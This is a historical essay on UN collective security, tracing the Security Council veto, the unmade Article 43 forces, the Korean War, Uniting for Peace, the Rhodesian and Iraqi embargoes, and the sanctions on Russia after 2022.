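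*The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) shows that the wartime powers disagreed about whether a permanent member could use the veto in its own disputes. An American plan of December 1943 already included a possible veto for the permanent members, contrary to the common belief that Stalin forced it on the Americans, but the plan required a party to the dispute to abstain. The Soviet Union rejected that condition. The League had expelled it for attacking Finland, and it expected few friends on the new Council, whereas the United States and Britain could usually count on enough votes to protect themselves.

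American leaders also came to see the advantages of the Soviet position. In January 1945 President Roosevelt worried about what would happen if the Council took up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico and the Americans had no vote. At Yalta the following month, he, Churchill and Stalin agreed that parties to a dispute would have to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement. Harry Truman, who became president in April, later wrote that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without the veto.

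The founders' first argument for the veto was that if the Council ordered action against the Soviet Union or the United States, members would have to ignore the order or fight a world war. Under the Charter, the five powers' chiefs of staff were to direct the Council's military operations, and they could hardly direct a war between two of their own countries. The great powers also expected to provide most of the forces, and the four governments that sponsored the conference argued that they could not be expected to fight because of a decision they had opposed.

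The League's history gave this argument some support, since Britain had been afraid to risk war even with Italy, a much weaker power than the Soviet Union of 1945. But the argument is much less persuasive as a defence of the veto's full scope. The veto applies equally to trade bans, which are less dangerous than invasions, and to action against a great power's clients, which in many cases would not start a world war. France had at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, but changed its mind partly because the veto was so broad. One of its diplomats wrote to Paris that a veto could keep the Council "from meddling unduly in affairs which are our own".

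### The objections at San Francisco

Many smaller states objected that permanent seats and vetoes contradicted the sovereign equality that the great powers had promised them during the war. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, accepted that the powers that would do the fighting should have a veto over the use of force, and objected only to "a veto on a talking match."

Delegates did not know whether the veto could block the discussion or investigation of a dispute. On 17 May New Zealand asked the sponsoring governments to explain, according to *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to Australia's acting prime minister. Only Britain replied. Its delegate, Sir Alexander Cadogan, thought the veto would not stop the Council from investigating a dispute. The smaller states then submitted 23 questions. On 1 June the Soviet government held that a permanent member could veto even discussion.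 Harry Hopkins, whom Truman had sent to Moscow, raised this with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin called the matter insignificant and gave way.

In their joint answer, the sponsors confirmed that a permanent member could not veto discussion but could veto an investigation and any step after it. They also said that if members disagreed over whether a question was procedural, a permanent member could veto that decision too.

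Australia proposed to remove the veto from peaceful settlement. The amendment lost by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions and five delegations absent. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, called the result "remarkable evidence of general approval" of his position, because Belgium, Canada, India and others that abstained had earlier supported it. This was a generous description of the defeat, but he was probably right about what the delegates thought. The sponsors had put pressure on them by making it clear that there would be no United Nations without the veto. The American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the committee to show what defeating the veto would mean. The committee then approved the voting rule by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

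The delegates at San Francisco knowingly accepted less than full collective security. The system they created could act against most states, but only if none of the Security Council's five permanent members objected.

### Why the Council never got its forces

In February 1946 the Council asked its Military Staff Committee, which represented the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members, to study how Article 43 should work. The committee reported on 30 April 1947. The United Nations' *Article 43*, an official survey of how the article has been applied, reprints the report's 41 articles. The five delegations agreed on 25 of them. The Soviet delegation accepted two more on a condition that the others refused, and the delegations disagreed on the other 14.

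The agreed articles describe a force drawn from the best-trained units of national armies and large enough to act promptly anywhere in the world. The permanent members would supply most of it at first, and a state that could not send troops could offer bases or passage instead. Nobody would press a government to enlarge its armed forces to contribute. The Military Staff Committee would direct strategy, but each contingent would keep its own commander, who could communicate directly with his government on any subject.

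Most of the disputes set the Soviet Union against the other four:

| Question | Soviet position | Position of the others |
|---|---|---|
| What each of the five should contribute | Forces equal in strength and composition, unless the Council allowed an exception | Forces comparable overall, with different proportions of land, sea and air units |
| Where the forces should wait | In the contributor's own territory, with an exception for former enemy countries | Wherever the contributor had a legal right to station them; France wanted a defined list of places |
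| When they should leave after an operation | Within 30 to 90 days, unless the Council decided otherwise | As soon as possible, on dates fixed by the Council |
| Whether members should promise bases | No, only assistance and passage under specific agreements | Yes; France wanted the agreements to name the bases, with others to be added if necessary |

The five powers also disagreed on other points. China and France wanted governments to be able to take their forces back in a national emergency, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opposed. Britain and France wanted the Council to be able to appoint separate commanders-in-chief for land, sea and air.

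The dispute over contributions mattered most, and each side had good reason to distrust the other's proposal. Under the Soviet rule, all five permanent members would have had to send equal forces of the same kind, so none could have sent more ships or aircraft than the weakest could match. China was fighting a civil war and had few of either, so most of America's strength would have gone unused. Under the other rule, the United States could have provided much of the fleet and air force, and the Soviet Union would have been helping to authorise a largely American force with bases around the world.

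The Council discussed the report in June and July 1947. It provisionally adopted the 25 agreed articles, failed to agree on contributions, and never went on to the other disputed articles. It did not return to the subject after its meeting of 15 July. No state has made an Article 43 agreement, so the Council has no forces to call on and in practice has to ask states to volunteer them, as the League Council would have had to.

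### Three resolutions in the Soviet Union's absence

Korea had been a Japanese colony until 1945, when Soviet troops occupied the land north of the 38th parallel and American troops the land south of it. Two rival governments took power in 1948. The General Assembly recognised the southern one as the only lawful government in Korea, though South Korea was not a UN member.

North Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel on 25 June 1950, and the Security Council met the same day. The Soviet delegate was absent because he had been boycotting the Council since January. He objected that Chiang Kai-shek's government still held China's seat, although the Communists had won the civil war and Chiang's government was by then confined mainly to Taiwan.

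The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 25 June 1950*, known as Resolution 82, passed by nine votes to none, with Yugoslavia abstaining. It found that the North Korean attack was a breach of the peace, called on the North to withdraw, and asked all UN members to help the United Nations and give the North no assistance. Two days later, the Council had a report from a UN commission already in South Korea that the North had neither stopped fighting nor withdrawn. The League's inquiry into Manchuria had taken much longer.

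On 27 June, in Resolution 83, the Council recommended that members give South Korea whatever help was necessary "to repel the armed attack". Seven members voted for it, the minimum required. Yugoslavia voted against, and Egypt and India did not vote. One of the seven votes came from Chiang's government, so the resolution would have failed if Beijing had held the Chinese seat and opposed it.

The Soviet government argued that the Council could not lawfully act without it, because Article 27(3) required the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. James thinks it far from obvious that the Council could act in a permanent member's absence, and notes that a writer in 1946 had assumed such an absence would defeat a resolution. Later practice went against the Soviet argument, as the Council treats only a negative vote as a veto. In 1971 the International Court of Justice said that members had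 generally accepted that an abstention does not block a decision.

Article 39 let the Council either recommend measures or decide on them, and in Korea it recommended them. Governments that stayed out of the war therefore did not breach their Article 25 duty to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council could hardly have ordered them to send troops, because none had made an Article 43 agreement to supply forces.

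In its *Resolution of 7 July 1950* (Resolution 84), the Security Council recommended that states volunteering forces place them under a unified command led by the United States. It asked the United States to choose the commander and to report to the Council "as appropriate", and allowed the command to fly the UN flag. The vote was seven to none, with Egypt, India and Yugoslavia abstaining. Truman appointed General Douglas MacArthur, who took his orders from Washington. The Military Staff Committee, which was supposed to direct such operations, had no part in this one.

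### Who sent troops

The UN had 60 members in November 1950. Sixteen of them, just over a quarter, sent fighting units to Korea, according to Anzac Portal's *United Nations Forces in the Korean War*, an Australian government history. They were the United States, Britain, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Colombia, Ethiopia, France, Greece, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the Philippines, South Africa, Thailand and Turkey. Denmark, India, Norway and Sweden sent medical units, which brought the share of members that sent people to the war to a third. Italy also sent a hospital, although it did not yet belong to the UN, according to *United Nations Command*, an American military history.

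The US Army's count of ground troops, reproduced by Korean War Online, shows how unevenly the states shared the burden.

| Date | South Korea | United States | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 1951 | 273,266 (49%) | 253,250 (46%) | 28,061 (5%) |
| 30 June 1952 | 376,418 (56%) | 265,864 (39%) | 35,769 (5%) |
| 31 July 1953 | 590,911 (63%) | 302,483 (32%) | 39,145 (4%) |

The South Korean figures include civilian trainees, so they overstate the number of soldiers. Another American-led source, United Nations Command's *United States*, puts the other countries' share in 1952 at 10 percent, about twice the army's figure. By either estimate, these countries provided a small part of the force, and more than half of their troops in 1951 and 1952 came from the British Commonwealth.

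South Korea was defending itself, so its soldiers do not show how much other states were willing to do for a victim. Without them, Americans made up about 90 percent of the ground troops in 1951 and 89 percent in 1953, according to the army's figures. These percentages also exclude naval and air forces.

### Collective security, or an American war under a UN flag?

Danzik's *Coalition Forces in the Korean War* (1994) calls the response "a remarkable display of collective support" and counts 49 countries that contributed supplies, food or equipment, besides those that sent troops and medical units. Much of the evidence fits this view. The Council identified the attacker within hours, and enough states acted to stop it, including some with little direct interest in Korea. Ethiopia, which League members had failed to save in 1936, sent a battalion. The United States had no treaty obliging it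 to defend South Korea and had withdrawn its occupation troops in 1949. At the armistice in July 1953, South Korea still existed and the front was close to the old dividing line.

A more sceptical reading is that the United States was following its own policy against communism in Asia, of which Korea was one part. Truman announced on 27 June that he had sent American air and naval forces to help South Korea, hours before the Council recommended military help. In the same statement he ordered the navy to prevent any attack on Taiwan and promised more military aid to the Philippines and to the French in Indochina, none of which the Council had asked for.

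Most of the countries that joined the Americans also had reasons to want their friendship. Six of the fifteen already belonged to NATO, the Western alliance founded in 1949, and Colombia was in the inter-American defence pact. Greece and Turkey joined NATO in 1952, and by the end of that year Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines had defence treaties with Washington. Only Ethiopia, South Africa and Thailand still had no such treaty. These ties make the other twelve countries' participation weaker evidence that states will accept losses for a country that does not matter to them, although they do not prove that the twelve fought only to win or keep American protection.

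An essay on collective security in American Foreign Relations, an online reference work, takes the sceptical view further, arguing that the great powers have always kept a way out of any general commitment, so that UN action becomes an instrument of national policy. Korea is a good example. The essay is much less convincing when it uses Korea to illustrate how hard it can be to establish who struck first, because UN observers were in the country at the time and Soviet archives opened in the 1990s show that Stalin had approved the North's plan to invade.

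The war's aims also changed. After MacArthur's landing at Inchon in September 1950 broke the North Korean army, the Americans wanted to unify the country. On 7 October the General Assembly recommended steps to ensure stability "throughout Korea", which the Americans took as approval to advance north. China sent in its army later that month. Any member could share the original aim of repelling the attack, but several governments, including India's, had warned against crossing the 38th parallel.

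The sceptical reading explains more of what happened. The United States was the pivotal state, the one whose participation decided whether enforcement would succeed. It would probably have fought without a UN resolution, since it had already started to, but it is very hard to imagine the others fighting without the United States. The UN still gave governments a lawful reason to join, brought the Americans some 39,000 additional ground troops by the end of the war, and made it easier for countries such as India to condemn the invasion without joining an alliance.

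### What the General Assembly could add

The Soviet delegate returned in August 1950, when it was his turn to preside over the Council. American officials concluded that the Council would do nothing more about Korea, according to United Nations University's *Origin of Uniting for Peace* (2024). They turned to the General Assembly, where nobody had a veto and the United States could then rely on a large majority. On 3 November the Assembly adopted their proposal by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions and the Soviet Union and its allies voting against.

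Under the UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950), the Assembly takes up a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Security Council from acting. It can recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet within 24 hours of a request by a majority of UN members or by any seven (now nine) members of the Council. The Council's request counts as procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. Lawyers disagree about whether a permanent member must have cast a veto first. Johnson thinks so in *Uniting for Peace* (2014), but most others consider the threat of a veto sufficient.

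The Assembly also tried to make up for the failure of Article 43. It recommended that every member keep units of its armed forces ready for UN service, and it set up a Collective Measures Committee to study how states could act together. But each government would send its units under its own constitutional processes, so it could still refuse. In a companion resolution, the Assembly asked the Security Council to find ways of putting Article 43 into effect soon. By the time of the UN's survey of Article 43, the Council had not considered the request.

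None of this allowed the Assembly to compel anyone. Article 25 requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, but they have no similar duty to follow the Assembly's recommendations. United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) therefore describes the resolution as a procedure for using powers the Assembly already had under the Charter.

On 30 November 1950, after China had intervened in Korea, the Soviet Union vetoed a draft Security Council resolution calling on Chinese forces to withdraw. In January 1951 the Council took Korea off its agenda, which allowed the Assembly to act, and on 1 February the Assembly found that China had committed aggression. In May it recommended that all states stop sending China and North Korea arms and other strategic goods, including petroleum, which League members had never managed to withhold from Italy. But each government was to decide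 which of its own exports the embargo covered, much as League members had judged their own duties under the resolutions of 1921. The Soviet Union rejected the Assembly's action as illegal and went on supplying China, so China had a large supplier outside the embargo from the start.

The Assembly used the new procedure twice in the autumn of 1956. After Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, Britain and France vetoed action in the Council. The Assembly called on the invaders to withdraw and created the first UN peacekeeping force, which Egypt agreed to admit. Britain and France left by the end of the year, largely because the United States refused to support the pound until they did. The Assembly also condemned the Soviet Union's armed intervention in Hungary, demanded that its troops leave and asked for an investigation. No government was prepared to put comparable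 pressure on Moscow, and the troops stayed in Hungary.

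## Rhodesia and Kuwait: two binding UN embargoes compared

The Security Council had only recommended action in Korea. It first ordered sanctions in December 1966, against Rhodesia. In August 1990, four days after Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait, it ordered a complete embargo on Iraq. UN members had the same legal duty to obey in both cases, but Rhodesia went on trading for fourteen years, while Iraq lost nearly all its trade within weeks.

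### From request to order

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony where white settlers, about one in twenty of the population, ran the government. On 11 November 1965 the prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence rather than accept British conditions that would move the colony towards majority rule. No state recognised the new regime. African and Asian governments wanted Britain to use force, but Harold Wilson's government had ruled that out and chose sanctions instead.

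Rhodesia looked like an easy target. It had no coast and no oil, and exports, above all tobacco, brought in about 40 percent of its national income. In January 1966 Wilson predicted that sanctions might end the rebellion within weeks rather than months. The Council tightened them in four steps:

- The UN Security Council's *Resolution 217* (1965), of 20 November, called on states to "do their utmost" to break economic relations, including the supply of oil. This was only a request.
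- The UN Security Council's *Resolution 221* (1966), of 9 April, called on Britain to stop oil for Rhodesia from reaching the port of Beira in Mozambique, by force if necessary.
- The UN Security Council's *Resolution 232* (1966), of 16 December, was the first binding order. It banned imports of Rhodesia's main products and the supply of arms, vehicles, aircraft and oil. Eleven members voted for it, and France, the Soviet Union, Bulgaria and Mali abstained.
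- The UN Security Council's *Resolution 253* (1968), of 29 May, extended the ban to almost all trade, investment and air links, with exceptions such as medicine and schoolbooks. The vote was unanimous. The Council also set up a committee to examine reports of violations, but gave it no power to punish anyone.

The Rhodesians had plenty of time to prepare. Gwande (2025), in *Propping up the rebellion*, notes that Wilson had warned Smith about sanctions as early as October 1964. Mining companies moved stockpiles to ports in neighbouring territories, where inspectors would find it harder to tell their origin. The government set up dummy companies abroad and "tourist" offices that arranged trade.

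Sanctions initially reduced Rhodesia's exports, from £142 million in 1965 to about £80 million in 1966. But South Africa and Portugal, which ruled Mozambique, refused to apply the sanctions, and false papers could disguise Rhodesian goods as South African. The UN committee later estimated that Rhodesia exported $640 million of goods in 1973, of which importing countries had declared only $171 million.

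### The patrol off Beira

A pipeline ran from Beira to Rhodesia's only refinery. Early in April 1966 the crew of a British frigate watched the Greek tanker *Joanna V* enter the port but could not use force because Greece had refused permission. Britain obtained Resolution 221 four days later and kept warships off Beira until Mozambique became independent in June 1975.

The patrol succeeded at Beira, but Rhodesia got enough oil by other routes. Mobley (2002), in *The Beira Patrol*, found that by September 1966 British ministers knew these routes were supplying about 220,000 gallons a day. The country needed 200,000 under rationing. In its first five years, the patrol intercepted 47 tankers and let 42 continue. One estimate put the patrol's total cost at £100 million.

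British planners considered a wider blockade. The navy would have needed seven aircraft carriers and at least sixty frigates, allowing for rotation, to cover every port in Mozambique and South Africa. Closing only Mozambique's two main ports would have needed about fifteen frigates, but oil could still have come overland from South Africa.

In *Honoured More in the Breach than in the Observance*, Mlambo dismisses the Beira patrol as a public relations exercise. That is a little unfair, because the patrol kept the cheapest route closed and made Rhodesia spend more foreign currency on rail transport. But Britain had drafted Resolution 221 to authorize only its own navy to act, and only at Beira, partly to keep the dispute from spreading to South Africa. It then could not withdraw the ships without appearing to give up on sanctions.

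### How the oil got through

The oil companies used middlemen to hide their sales. Gwande, drawing on an investigation that an American church group published in 1976, describes how Mobil's subsidiaries did it before 1968:

1. GENTA, a company that the Rhodesian government secretly owned, ordered fuel from Mobil in South Africa.
2. Mobil sold that amount to SASOL, South Africa's state oil company, which sold it to a South African forwarding firm.
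3. The forwarding firm sent its bill to Mobil in Rhodesia, which paid on GENTA's behalf.
4. GENTA divided the fuel among the Rhodesian branches of Mobil, Caltex, Total, Shell and BP.

No document recorded a sale by Mobil in South Africa to anyone in Rhodesia. Freight Services, part of the Anglo American mining group, later took over as the main middleman.

Other governments also supported sanctions in public while their companies ignored them. Rhodesia's air force flew at least fifty French-made helicopters. Gabon gave an airline papers describing Rhodesian beef as Gabonese, although Gabon produced no beef. In 1977 Gabon hosted a meeting of African ministers that condemned countries for breaking sanctions.

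### What the Bingham Report found

In 1977, after campaigners published evidence against Shell and BP, the British government asked the lawyer Thomas Bingham to investigate. His report, written with S. M. Gray and published in September 1978, found that the two companies had supplied Rhodesia for most of the time since 1965. One of the suppliers, Shell Mozambique, was registered in London and so was directly subject to British sanctions law.

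Early in 1968 the companies changed the arrangement so that the French company Total supplied their share of Rhodesia's oil and received the same amount from them in return. George Thomson, the Commonwealth Secretary, discussed this swap with company executives in February 1968 and February 1969. The swap appealed because ministers could say no British company was supplying Rhodesia, although just as much oil arrived. It lapsed in 1971 and direct supply resumed. The London head offices learned of this in 1974 and did not tell the government.

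Mlambo puts Shell and BP's deliveries at about two million tons over the decade, or nearly 20 percent of Rhodesia's needs. The percentage looks too low, because two million tons would have lasted Rhodesia more than seven years at its rationed 1966 rate of consumption.

The Foreign Secretary, David Owen, defended earlier ministers in the Commons as honest men facing enormous political problems (Hansard, 1978). Mlambo accuses them of knowingly allowing the trade. Wilson's own position is unclear. Mlambo quotes him as admitting in 1978 that he had known British oil was reaching Rhodesia. In his *1978 Speech on Rhodesia*, discussing a newspaper report of a later exchange arrangement, Wilson said that three prime ministers had been unaware of "this disreputable traffic". But the trade was hardly a secret, since newspapers and television had covered it, as The Spectator (1978) pointed out.

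The records of Thomson's meetings support Mlambo on what the government knew, but Owen was more convincing about what it could have achieved. In 1970 the American company Esso had offered to supply all of Rhodesia's oil at a large discount, so other sellers could easily have replaced Shell and BP. In 1967 and 1968 ministers considered rationing the oil that entered Lourenço Marques (now Maputo), Mozambique's southern port. They gave up the idea because other Western governments would not join them and they refused to confront South Africa economically on their own.

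In November 1968 the UN General Assembly called for sanctions on South Africa and Portugal for refusing to comply with the embargo on Rhodesia. Britain and the United States voted against. This was second-order free-riding, in which states that apply sanctions don't help punish those that refuse to. League members did much the same in 1935, when they declined to penalise Austria and Hungary for not joining the sanctions on Italy. Britain also had large investments in South Africa to protect.

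### The Byrd Amendment

The United States broke the embargo openly, while most other governments that broke it denied doing so. In November 1971 President Nixon signed a military spending bill containing the Byrd Amendment, which stopped the president from banning imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while the United States imported the same material from a communist one. American companies could therefore buy Rhodesian chrome. Supporters argued that this would reduce dependence on the Soviet Union.

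The Byrd Amendment authorized imports from Rhodesia that violated Resolution 253, which the United States had voted for as a permanent member of the Security Council. American imports from Rhodesia rose from $115,000 in 1970 to $25.7 million in 1973. The 1973 total was only about 4 percent of Rhodesia's estimated exports, so the amendment probably damaged the embargo's authority more than its economic effect.

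American courts did not restore the ban. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Diggs v. Schultz* describes an unsuccessful challenge on behalf of Black members of Congress and Zimbabwean exiles. The government's chief auditor, Staats (1977), explained in *Implementation of Economic Sanctions Against Rhodesia* that the imports violated the UN sanctions but were legal in the United States. He also found that American agencies gave the remaining restrictions low priority; the Treasury office responsible for imports had three investigators. In March 1977, Congress passed *Public Law 95-12*, which allowed the president to enforce the UN ban.

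### What ended white rule

Historians disagree about how much sanctions contributed, and the evidence does not support a percentage estimate. Mlambo considers them largely a sham and points out that Rhodesia's economy thrived until 1974. William Minter and Elizabeth Schmidt argued in 1988 that they had put real pressure on the regime. Gwande gives more weight to regional changes after 1975.

The timing of Smith's concession supports Gwande. After nine years, sanctions had still not brought majority rule. Portugal's dictatorship fell in April 1974, and Mozambique then became independent under a government that supported Rhodesia's African nationalists. This allowed guerrillas to operate along Rhodesia's long eastern border. In March 1976 Mozambique closed the border to Rhodesian trade, leaving South Africa as Rhodesia's only friendly neighbour. South Africa, facing its own crisis after the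 Soweto uprising, wanted a settlement and held back supplies. In September 1976 Smith publicly accepted majority rule within two years, although the talks that followed failed.

By November 1978 martial law covered about half of Rhodesia, and 900 of its 3,000 primary schools had closed. Hansard records Douglas Hurd, a Conservative MP just back from the country, saying that Rhodesians had found a way of living with sanctions but not with the war. The parties reached a settlement in London in December 1979, and the country became independent as Zimbabwe in April 1980.

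The war was the main reason white rule ended, and the end of Portuguese rule greatly strengthened the guerrillas. Sanctions helped by making the war harder for Smith's government to fund and by giving it something to gain from a settlement. Owen also argued that the failure of sanctions had encouraged Africans to take up arms. If so, the states that broke the embargo to protect white rule helped to bring on the war.

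### Kuwait: a complete embargo in four days

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council demanded that Iraq withdraw the same day. On 6 August, in Resolution 661, the Council ordered all UN members to stop trading with Iraq and occupied Kuwait and to block transfers of money to them. It exempted medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. Thirteen members voted in favour, and Cuba and Yemen abstained.

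Oil brought in more than nine-tenths of Iraq's export earnings. Iraq exported about 2.7 million barrels a day, most of it through pipelines across Turkey and Saudi Arabia. Turkey closed its pipelines on 7 August, and Saudi Arabia stopped Iraqi shipments by the middle of the month. Syria had shut another pipeline in 1982. Iraq's remaining outlet was a short coast on the Persian Gulf, where Western warships were gathering. On 25 August, Resolution 665 authorised the navies working with Kuwait's government to stop and inspect ships. Unlike the Beira resolution, it did not limit enforcement to one country's navy or one port.

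In early December, CIA director William Webster told Congress that the embargo had stopped 97 percent of Iraq's exports and more than 90 percent of its imports. Jordan still received some Iraqi oil by lorry, but lorries could not replace the pipelines.

### Why almost every state complied

The facts were clear without a commission of inquiry. Iraq had occupied Kuwait, a UN member, and announced on 8 August that it was annexing it. The Security Council voted unanimously the next day to declare the annexation void, with even Cuba and Yemen in favour.

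Iraq's invasion of Iran in September 1980 was also a clear attack, but the Council called for an end to the fighting without naming Iraq as the attacker or demanding that it withdraw. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the permanent members had stronger reasons to co-operate. The Soviet Union was Iraq's main arms supplier and had a friendship treaty with it, but Mikhail Gorbachev wanted good relations with the West. On 3 August the Soviet and American foreign ministers jointly called for a halt to arms deliveries to Iraq. China did not veto the sanctions.

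The embargo removed more than 4 million barrels a day of Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil exports from the market, and the price of oil roughly doubled by October. Saudi Arabia then raised its output by about 3 million barrels a day, and other producers made up most of the rest. Importing countries could therefore obey the embargo without running short, and the producers that replaced the missing oil made money by doing so.

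The United States was also ready to fight. American troops began arriving in Saudi Arabia in the second week of August, which made it safer for the Saudis to close the pipeline. Twenty-one countries asked the Council for help with their losses under Article 50. The Council had no fund to pay them, but the United States, Japan, European governments and the Gulf monarchies organised aid for Turkey, Egypt and Jordan. In 1968 the Council had asked members to help Zambia, which depended heavily on trade with Rhodesia, but it could not make them pay.

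### Would the embargo have been enough?

On 29 November, in Resolution 678, the Council authorised states working with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq did not withdraw by 15 January 1991. Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. As in Korea, the Council relied on member states to volunteer forces.

Many Americans thought it was too soon for war. The day before the vote, Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that waiting twelve to eighteen months for sanctions to work would be worthwhile if it avoided a war. The economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott estimated that the embargo would cost Iraq nearly half its national output, far more than in earlier cases where sanctions had succeeded.

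Webster agreed that the damage was severe and expected Iraq to run short of foreign currency by spring. But he doubted that hardship would force Saddam Hussein out of Kuwait, even after another six to twelve months. He expected Iraq's air force to weaken before its army. The army was dug in and not fighting, so it needed few imported parts and, he thought, could stay close to full readiness for perhaps nine months.

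President Bush's officials added that the coalition might weaken before Iraq did, and that Kuwaitis were suffering under occupation. Bush himself had made a long wait harder to sustain in November, when he ordered enough reinforcements to nearly double the American force. On 12 January the Senate approved the use of force by 52 votes to 47. Air attacks began on 17 January, and by the end of February the coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait.

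Nobody can know whether Crowe's longer timetable would have worked. Saddam's survival under broad UN sanctions until 2003 is weak evidence about 1990, because the Council was later demanding disarmament, and American leaders had suggested that sanctions would last as long as he stayed in power. In 1990 he could have ended them by leaving Kuwait. The embargo stopped nearly all of Iraq's trade but did not force it to withdraw within five months.

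### The differences that mattered

Resolution 253 on Rhodesia and Resolution 661 on Iraq both banned almost all trade and bound every UN member, so the legal duty does not explain why the embargo on Iraq was so much tighter. The Council moved much faster in 1990, which gave Iraq less time to prepare, but South Africa and Portugal would have refused to comply in 1965 even if the Council had acted as quickly.

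The amount of oil involved made a large difference. A few trains and lorries could carry Rhodesia's 200,000 gallons a day (about 5,700 barrels), and many companies were glad to sell it. Iraq had to export more than 450 times as much to keep its old income. It needed pipelines and tankers, which are easy to find and stop, and its customers could buy elsewhere.

The neighbours also had opposite interests. South Africa, the neighbour that mattered most to Rhodesia, wanted sanctions to fail because it expected to be their next target. Saudi Arabia feared that Iraq would invade it next. Britain and the United States would not penalise South Africa for supplying Rhodesia, whereas in 1990 the United States sent an army to protect Saudi Arabia. If the Saudis had kept their pipeline open and the United States had tolerated it, Iraq could have gone on exporting more than a million barrels a day even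 though Resolution 661 was binding.

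## Ukraine and Iran since 2022: enforcement when permanent members refuse

The Security Council could impose an embargo on Iraq in 1990 because no permanent member voted against it. When Russia, a permanent member, invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it could veto any Council action against it, so other states had to decide for themselves whether to act. Three years later, UN sanctions on Iran returned through a procedure that no veto could stop, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

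### One veto and 141 votes

The day after the invasion, Albania and the United States asked the Council to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia vetoed the draft. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. According to Security Council Report's *S/2022/155* (2022), 81 UN members co-sponsored the draft.

The sponsors had softened their text so that China would abstain. It "deplored" the aggression instead of condemning it, as bne IntelliNews reported, and it no longer mentioned Chapter VII. Even without the Russian veto, the resolution would not have obliged any state to impose sanctions. Norway's delegate argued that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained, but the Council counted Russia's vote.

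On 27 February the Council called the General Assembly into emergency session under the Uniting for Peace procedure, which it had last used this way in 1982. The UN General Assembly's *Aggression against Ukraine* (2022) records the 2 March vote as 141 in favour and 5 against, with 35 abstentions. Only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria voted with Russia. China, India and South Africa were among the abstainers, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN.

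The majority held for a year, and in February 2023 the Assembly repeated its demand by 141 votes to 7. In February 2025, on the third anniversary of the invasion, a similar resolution won only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it alongside Russia.

### Why most of the 141 imposed no sanctions

By a generous count, about 45 UN members imposed sanctions on Russia. They were the 27 members of the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and some smaller states, several of which copied the EU's measures. They made up less than a third of the governments that condemned the invasion and less than a quarter of the UN's membership, whereas nearly all League members had joined the sanctions against Italy. But the 45 were rich, and together they produced more than half of the world's output.

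The rest of the 141 had no obligation to impose sanctions. The Assembly could not require them, and its resolution, unlike the one against China in 1951, did not ask for them. A few governments without a direct stake acted anyway. Singapore's foreign minister told parliament that a world in which might is right would threaten the survival of small states, much as Haiti's delegate had argued in 1935. Switzerland, which the League had excused from all sanctions in 1938, adopted the EU's measures four days after the invasion.

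India had several reasons to stay out. Russia supplied nearly half of India's imported weapons and soon offered it cheap oil. India's UN ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, explained the abstention in the Council by saying it was "a matter of regret that the path of diplomacy was given up", according to Inquirer News' *Russia vetoes UN Security action on Ukraine as China abstains*. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, later complained that Europeans treated their own problems as the world's problems but did not do the same for anyone else's.

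Brazil, which Axios had counted as a swing vote, voted to condemn the invasion in both the Council and the Assembly. But it imposed no sanctions, and its farmers bought more than a fifth of their imported fertiliser from Russia. South Africa traded very little with Russia, so economic loss cannot explain its position. Its governing party had received Soviet support in the struggle against apartheid, and President Cyril Ramaphosa partly blamed NATO's expansion for the war and hoped to mediate.

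All six Gulf monarchies voted for the Assembly's resolution. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates also set oil production with Russia through the OPEC+ group, which cut its output target by two million barrels a day in October 2022. In 1990 the Saudis had raised output to support the embargo on Iraq, but Iraqi troops were then on their border.

India, Brazil and South Africa also argued, correctly, that only the Security Council can oblige a state to impose sanctions. But Russia's veto rules out any such order against Russia, so it is hard to tell from the Ukrainian case alone whether governments that make this argument would comply with a Council order.

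### Nine months to an oil embargo

Oil was Russia's most valuable export, and in 2021 the EU bought nearly half of it. The United States, which had bought little Russian oil, banned it within two weeks of the invasion. EU governments adopted their embargo on 3 June 2022 but delayed its start until 5 December for crude arriving by sea and 5 February 2023 for refined products.

They needed the time to find other suppliers, because many refineries ran on Russian crude. Russia used the same months to find other buyers and ships. In the first 100 days of the invasion, it earned about €93 billion from fossil fuels, more than half of it from the EU. A Belgian delegate had warned in 1935 that Italy would use any delay to stock up on oil, and an exporter benefits from advance notice in much the same way.

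The embargo also left out oil from the Druzhba pipeline, which supplies landlocked Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. EU sanctions need the agreement of every member, and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, would not agree without this exemption. Germany and Poland gave up their pipeline purchases voluntarily, which left about a tenth of the EU's earlier imports outside the ban.

The exemption later contributed to a delay in new sanctions. Early in 2026, Hungary and Slovakia blocked a new package because of a dispute with Ukraine over the damaged pipeline, then let it pass in April after repairs (Liboreiro, 2026, *EU agrees fresh sanctions on Russia*).

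### How the price cap was meant to work

The EU had also decided to stop its companies from insuring, financing or carrying Russian oil for customers anywhere in the world. Insurers based mainly in London and Europe covered about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, so American officials feared that the ban would remove millions of barrels a day from the market. They proposed letting Western companies keep serving Russian cargoes if the oil sold at or below a fixed price. The G7 countries, the EU and Australia set the cap for crude at $60 a barrel from 5 December 2022.

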